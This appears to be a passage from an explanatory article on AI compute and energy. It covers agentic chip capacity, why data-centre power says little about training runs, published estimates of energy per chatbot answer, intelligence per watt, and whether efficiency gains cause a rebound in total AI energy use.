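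By this index, Nvidia's GB300 chip can do eight times as much agentic inference as an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, but its peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic is only about 2.5 times as high. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, supplied about 73% of the world's agentic capacity in mid-2026 but only half of its peak arithmetic.

The 4.6-fold figure has a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, which covers uncertainty about how many chips of each type companies have bought. The range does not cover other possible errors, such as differences between chips' calculated and actual throughput. In a test with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half of its calculated throughput. If older chips come closer to theirs, the index overstates the growth in agentic capacity.

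Growth is also likely to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agentic capacity as those sold a year earlier, less than the 4.6-fold growth of the whole stock. Epoch AI expects the next step, from Nvidia's GB300 to its VR200, to bring a 2.2-fold gain per chip instead of an eightfold one.

The index leaves out improvements in software and models. If new software doubled the number of requests a chip could handle, or a new model completed the same task with half as many tokens, a data centre could do more useful work while its power, H100-equivalents and index score stayed the same.

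### Why a site's power does not reveal a model's training

If SpaceXAI used all of Colossus 2's summer capacity of 2.2 × 10^21 operations a second for a single training run, 90 days at 40% utilisation would give 6.8 × 10^27 FLOP, almost 14 times the estimate for Grok 4. If one company had a third of the site and used half of its share for the run, the total would be 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. The site would look the same from above in both cases and could draw about the same power.

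The second case is closer to how companies use these sites. Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use Colossus 2 alongside SpaceXAI, and the exact division between users is often secret at such sites. Each company also divides its share between training, experiments and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve its products and half for research and development. Final training runs accounted for about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. If they took the same share of its research compute in 2025, they used about 5% of its total compute.

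A large training run can also use more than one site. Ostrovsky expects companies to connect data centres with fibre-optic cable when a run needs more power than one location can supply. The power of a single site then doesn't limit the size of the run.

Chip ownership is also a poor guide to who has the most compute for frontier models. Google and Meta together own about a third of the world's AI chips by computing capacity, but they use many of them for other purposes, such as recommending posts and advertisements, and Google rents many out. Epoch AI estimates that the five leading AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

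SpaceXAI built the largest data centre by power, but it probably used less compute at the end of 2025 than any of the other four companies. It had about 615,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 1.2 million for Anthropic and 1.7 million for OpenAI. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceXAI's older Memphis site, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts at 340 MW, and it also rents part of Colossus 2. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 later set the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

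## Energy per answer

A data centre's power shows how much electricity its owner can use, but not how many answers that electricity produces. Estimates of the energy used per chatbot answer range from less than 0.1 to 40 watt-hours (Wh). A watt-hour is 3,600 joules, enough to light a 10-watt bulb for six minutes. Much of the spread comes from differences in the assumed answer length and the equipment included.

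### From 3 watt-hours to 0.3

The best-known early figure is about 3 Wh for a ChatGPT query, which Alex de Vries published in 2023. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) arrives at about 0.3 Wh for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general-purpose model at the time. The calculation goes from tokens to energy:

energy per answer = 2 × N × output tokens ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation) × power per chip

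Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters active for each token. Epoch AI assumed 100 billion active parameters and an answer of 500 tokens, or about 400 words. The answer then takes 2 × 10^11 × 500 = 10^14 FLOP. An H100 has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, but Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of only 10% because memory limits how fast a chip can generate text. The answer therefore takes about one second on one chip. Including its share of the server, cooling and other overhead, the chip draws up to 1,500 watts, and about 70% of that on average. At 1,050 watts, the answer uses about 1,050 joules, or 0.29 Wh.

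De Vries relied on an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which assumed 175 billion parameters and 2,000 output tokens. If energy rises in proportion to both, the longer answer accounts for a factor of 4 and the larger model for a factor of 1.75, which multiply to 7. Older chips, 4,000 input tokens per query and servers running at full power can explain the rest of the tenfold difference.

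The assumed answer length affects the estimate most, and 2,000 tokens was too long for a typical answer. Epoch AI cites a large set of chatbot conversations in which answers averaged under 270 tokens. Epoch AI's own estimate is also uncertain, because different assumptions about the model, its utilisation and the answer length give values from 0.1 to 4 Wh.

The formula also leaves out processing the prompt, which takes negligible energy for a typed question but not for a long document. Epoch AI estimates 2.5 Wh for a query with 10,000 tokens of input and almost 40 Wh for one with 100,000. The energy grows faster than the length of the input because the model compares tokens with one another.

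### Google's measurement

Google, which can measure energy use that outsiders have to estimate, reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt in its Gemini apps used 0.24 Wh. According to Mytton's *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, AI chips took 58% of that energy, ordinary processors and memory 24%, and spare capacity and data-centre overhead 18%. A study that measured only the AI chips would therefore report about 0.14 Wh, little more than half of Google's figure.

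Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt is the best evidence on a product in everyday use, but the company did not disclose how long the prompts and answers were or which models wrote the answers. The median also does not reflect the most demanding prompts, which may use far more energy.

### Long reasoning answers

Researchers at Microsoft estimated how much longer answers raise the energy. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, started from the speed of a busy server and used PUE to account for cooling and other overhead:

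energy per answer = server power × PUE × output tokens ÷ tokens per second

Oviedo and colleagues took the speeds from published tests of open-weight models and ran the calculation for 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and PUE. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, an ordinary answer with a median length of 300 tokens took 0.31 Wh, and half the results fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. A reasoning answer with a median length of 5,000 tokens took 3.91 Wh.

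The energy a server uses per token depends on how many requests it handles at once. In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (2026) ran seven model configurations on a server with eight H100s, first fully loaded and then with one request at a time. The fully loaded server produced tokens 11 times as fast but drew only 1.5 times as much power, so each token took on average 6.6 times as much energy when requests ran one at a time. This is why laboratory tests without batching gave energy estimates that Oviedo and colleagues consider 4 to 20 times too high for commercial services.

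| Source | Answer | Energy (Wh) | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Vries | ChatGPT, 2023 | 3 | Chips and servers |
| Epoch AI | GPT-4o, 500 tokens | 0.3 | Chips, servers and cooling |
| Google | Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | Chips, servers, cooling and spare machines |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Ordinary, 300 tokens | 0.31 | Chips, servers and cooling |
| Oviedo and colleagues | Reasoning, 5,000 tokens | 3.91 | Chips, servers and cooling |
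| Ostrovsky | Reply to a 100-word prompt, 2026 | 0.6 | Running the model and a share of developing it |

The close agreement between 0.24, 0.3 and 0.31 Wh is partly luck, since the figures cover different equipment and answer lengths, but they rule out 3 Wh as a typical value for a short answer in 2025. *How much energy does AI really use* (Peters, 2025) mentions an outside estimate of up to 40 Wh for GPT-5. At the rate Oviedo and colleagues found for reasoning answers, 40 Wh would be enough to generate about 50,000 tokens, which is possible for a hard problem but not for an everyday question.

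The mean energy per answer is higher than the median. Oviedo and colleagues put the total for a billion ordinary queries at 0.73 gigawatt-hours (GWh), or 0.73 Wh each. This includes a factor of 1.31 for idle machines, spare capacity and networking. Without that factor, the mean is 0.56 Wh, still nearly twice the median, because a minority of long answers uses much of the energy. If one query in ten needs long reasoning, the total rises to 1.7 GWh, and those queries use about 60% of it.

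### Intelligence per watt

None of these figures depends on whether the answer is correct. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, combined accuracy with electricity use in two ways:

intelligence per watt = average accuracy ÷ average power

intelligence per joule = average accuracy ÷ average energy per query

A slow chip that draws little power can score well per watt and still use a lot of energy on each query.

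Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 models on eight kinds of chip. Each model had at most 20 billion active parameters, small enough to run on a powerful personal computer. They used a million queries, about half real chatbot prompts and half reasoning questions, plus two standard knowledge tests. A small model succeeded on a chatbot prompt if another model judged its answer at least as good as a much larger model's. To measure progress, they paired the best small model of each year with the best chip for running it locally. The table also includes the power implied by their results.

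| Year | Model | Chip | Accuracy | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B | Nvidia Quadro RTX 6000 | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | Nvidia RTX 6000 Ada | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | Apple M4 Max | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

Intelligence per watt, which is accuracy divided by power, rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to better models and 1.7 to better chips. These factors match the rise in accuracy from 23.2% to 71.3% and the fall in power from 293 to 171 watts. Intelligence per joule rose 18-fold, with a factor of 3.1 from models and 5.9 from chips. The chip factor is larger per joule because newer chips also finish sooner.

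The per-joule split may overstate the chips' contribution. Gpt-oss-120b activates about 5 billion parameters for each token and Mixtral about 13 billion, so the newer model should need less energy per token on any chip. Accuracy also cannot exceed 100%, so a model that answered every query correctly would raise the 2025 result by a factor of only 1.4 at the same power, however much more it could do on harder problems.

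### A study that found no trend

An October 2026 study by Yang and Armour seems inconsistent with this progress. They tested 86 open-weight models, released between July 2024 and August 2026, on seven benchmarks in areas including science, mathematics, coding and tool use. They kept the chips fully loaded and measured only the energy the chips used.

Energy per benchmark point showed no detectable trend with release date on any of their three main hardware platforms. The fitted lines rose by a factor of 1.07 to 1.77 a year, which would mean worsening efficiency, but all the 95% intervals included no change. The best configurations on the three platforms still used 5, 12 and 32 times less energy per point than the oldest ones.

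Differences in sampling explain most of the conflict between the two studies. *Intelligence per Watt* follows one leading combination of model and chip per year, whereas Yang and Armour's trend lines include every model they tested. The best results in Yang and Armour's data also improved over time. But the best result so far can only improve or stay level, so testing more models tends to raise it even if the typical model makes no progress.

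Yang and Armour also compared models on the same hardware, which excludes any gain from better chips. That leaves only the gain from better models, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues put at threefold. Most of the period Saad-Falcon and colleagues studied came before mid-2025, and Yang and Armour's sample has few models released that early. A trend is hard to detect over such a short time when energy per point varies between models by a factor of 27 to 114 on the same platform.

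Reasoning modes add to the difference. Yang and Armour tested many models both with and without reasoning. Switching it on raised energy use 3.7-fold on average but raised the combined score by a median of only 4.5 points, so a model could become more capable and less efficient at once. The limit on answer length, up to 32,000 tokens, reduced efficiency further, because an answer cut off before its conclusion used energy but scored nothing. On average, 17% of answers reached the limit with reasoning on, compared with 3% without it.

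Yang and Armour looked at 30 cases in which a developer had replaced a model with a newer one of the same size. Energy per point fell by a median of only 3%. The newer models scored 7.6 points higher without reasoning, for about the same energy, but 1.3 points lower with reasoning, while using 6% less. They had therefore improved mainly at answering directly, which is hidden when the ratio combines both modes.

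Neither study measures the closed models that most people use. Together they suggest that a careful buyer can get much more capability per joule than a few years ago, but that a newer model is not necessarily more efficient.

### Why energy per answer can rise or fall

The energy used to generate an answer is the number of tokens times the energy per token. Smaller models reduce the energy per token, while longer reasoning increases the number of tokens. Either change can accompany an improvement in capability.

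In an informal test, Epoch AI found that o3-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI released in early 2025, wrote about 2.5 times as many tokens as GPT-4o. Its price per token was 44% of GPT-4o's. If price is a fair guide to energy, an answer from o3-mini used about 1.1 times as much energy as one from GPT-4o (2.5 × 0.44), so the savings from the smaller model roughly offset the extra tokens from reasoning.

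At Google the savings were much larger. Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint* reports that the energy used by the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in 12 months while the quality of the answers improved. *Google study directly measures electricity water use and greenhouse emissions* places the fall between May 2024 and May 2025. The median prompt must therefore have used about 8 Wh in May 2024, about 26 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, a model released that month. Google's earlier service was probably unusually inefficient or ran on much larger models, so other companies are unlikely to match this rate of improvement.

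In other cases, capability and energy rise together. When Yang and Armour raised the token limit for four reasoning models above the usual 32,000, the models' scores on the AIME mathematics competition rose by 7 to 25 points, and they used up to 6.1 times as much energy. The last tokens of a very long answer took 2 to 4.9 times as much energy as the first ones, because the stored text filled the chips' memory, so they could process fewer requests at once. Oviedo and colleagues assumed a constant speed for long answers, so their method underestimates the energy used by the longest ones.

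Energy per answer is therefore a poor guide to capability. Among configurations that scored at least 80% on AIME, a correct answer took from 1.5 to 50 Wh, partly because the hardware differed. On a single chip, IBM's Granite 4.2 with reasoning scored 77.6 across the benchmarks, while Google's Gemma 4 without reasoning scored 79.5 and used one twenty-seventh of the energy.

### Cheaper answers and total use

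Total energy use can rise even when each answer takes less energy, which economists call the rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons, an economist writing about coal in 1865, called it "a confusion of ideas" to expect more efficient use of fuel to reduce consumption. James Watt's steam engine did more work per tonne of coal, which made steam power worthwhile in industries that had never used it, and England burned more coal than before.

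Suppose the energy per answer falls tenfold. If people then ask for five times as many answers, total energy use halves, so the rebound in demand cancels part of the saving. If they ask for twenty times as many, total use doubles, which is the outcome Jevons described. Longer answers also add to total use, since a company can use the saved energy for more reasoning instead of more users.

Demand for AI has grown fast. According to Ostrovsky, ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to roughly a billion in June 2026. Epoch AI's article of February 2025 gives a figure of a billion ChatGPT messages a day, and Oviedo and colleagues cite 2.5 billion by July 2025. Data centre power has meanwhile roughly doubled each year. Ostrovsky concludes that larger models and the demand they attract have outweighed the savings from better hardware and software.

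These figures show that total use rose while efficiency improved, but a rebound requires that better efficiency caused the rise. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) assert in *Photons = Tokens* that it did, arguing that DeepSeek's cheap models caused a surge in demand in early 2025 and that each tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold. The timing alone cannot establish this, because models were also becoming more capable and better known. A good test would hold the model fixed, cut its price and measure how much its use rose. Oviedo and colleagues and Saad-Falcon and colleagues both raise the possibility of a rebound, but neither group measured it.

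A simple parallel with coal is also doubtful. By Ostrovsky's count, more than 90% of American AI users have free chatbots, so cheaper answers don't change what they pay, though they could lead companies to offer longer answers or higher limits. Electricity is also a small part of the cost of an answer. In Yang and Armour's comparison of four hardware platforms, the chips for a given workload cost $24,000 to $34,000, while their electricity cost $500 to $1,700 a year. Saving electricity alone would therefore lower prices very little. A rebound is more plausible when a better model or better software also saves chip time, as most improvements in this area do.

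Efficiency has also sometimes improved faster than demand has grown. Oviedo and colleagues cite a 1999 forecast that the internet could use half of America's electricity by 2010, but data centres peaked at about 2%. AI has so far looked more like Jevons's example of coal, whose use rose as steam engines became more efficient. There is not enough evidence to tell how much of AI's growth is a rebound from efficiency gains.

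Total energy mainly measures demand. If twice as many people use an unchanged model, inference energy roughly doubles and capability stays the same. Growth in total energy is still indirect evidence of capability, since people use AI more when it is useful, but prices, marketing and free access also affect how much they use it.

In one scenario that Oviedo and colleagues calculated, a billion ordinary queries a day take 0.73 GWh with the baseline technology. In another, a tenth of the billion queries need long reasoning, but with moderately better models, software and chips, the total is still only 0.8 GWh. The two services use similar amounts of energy, although the second can solve problems that the first cannot.
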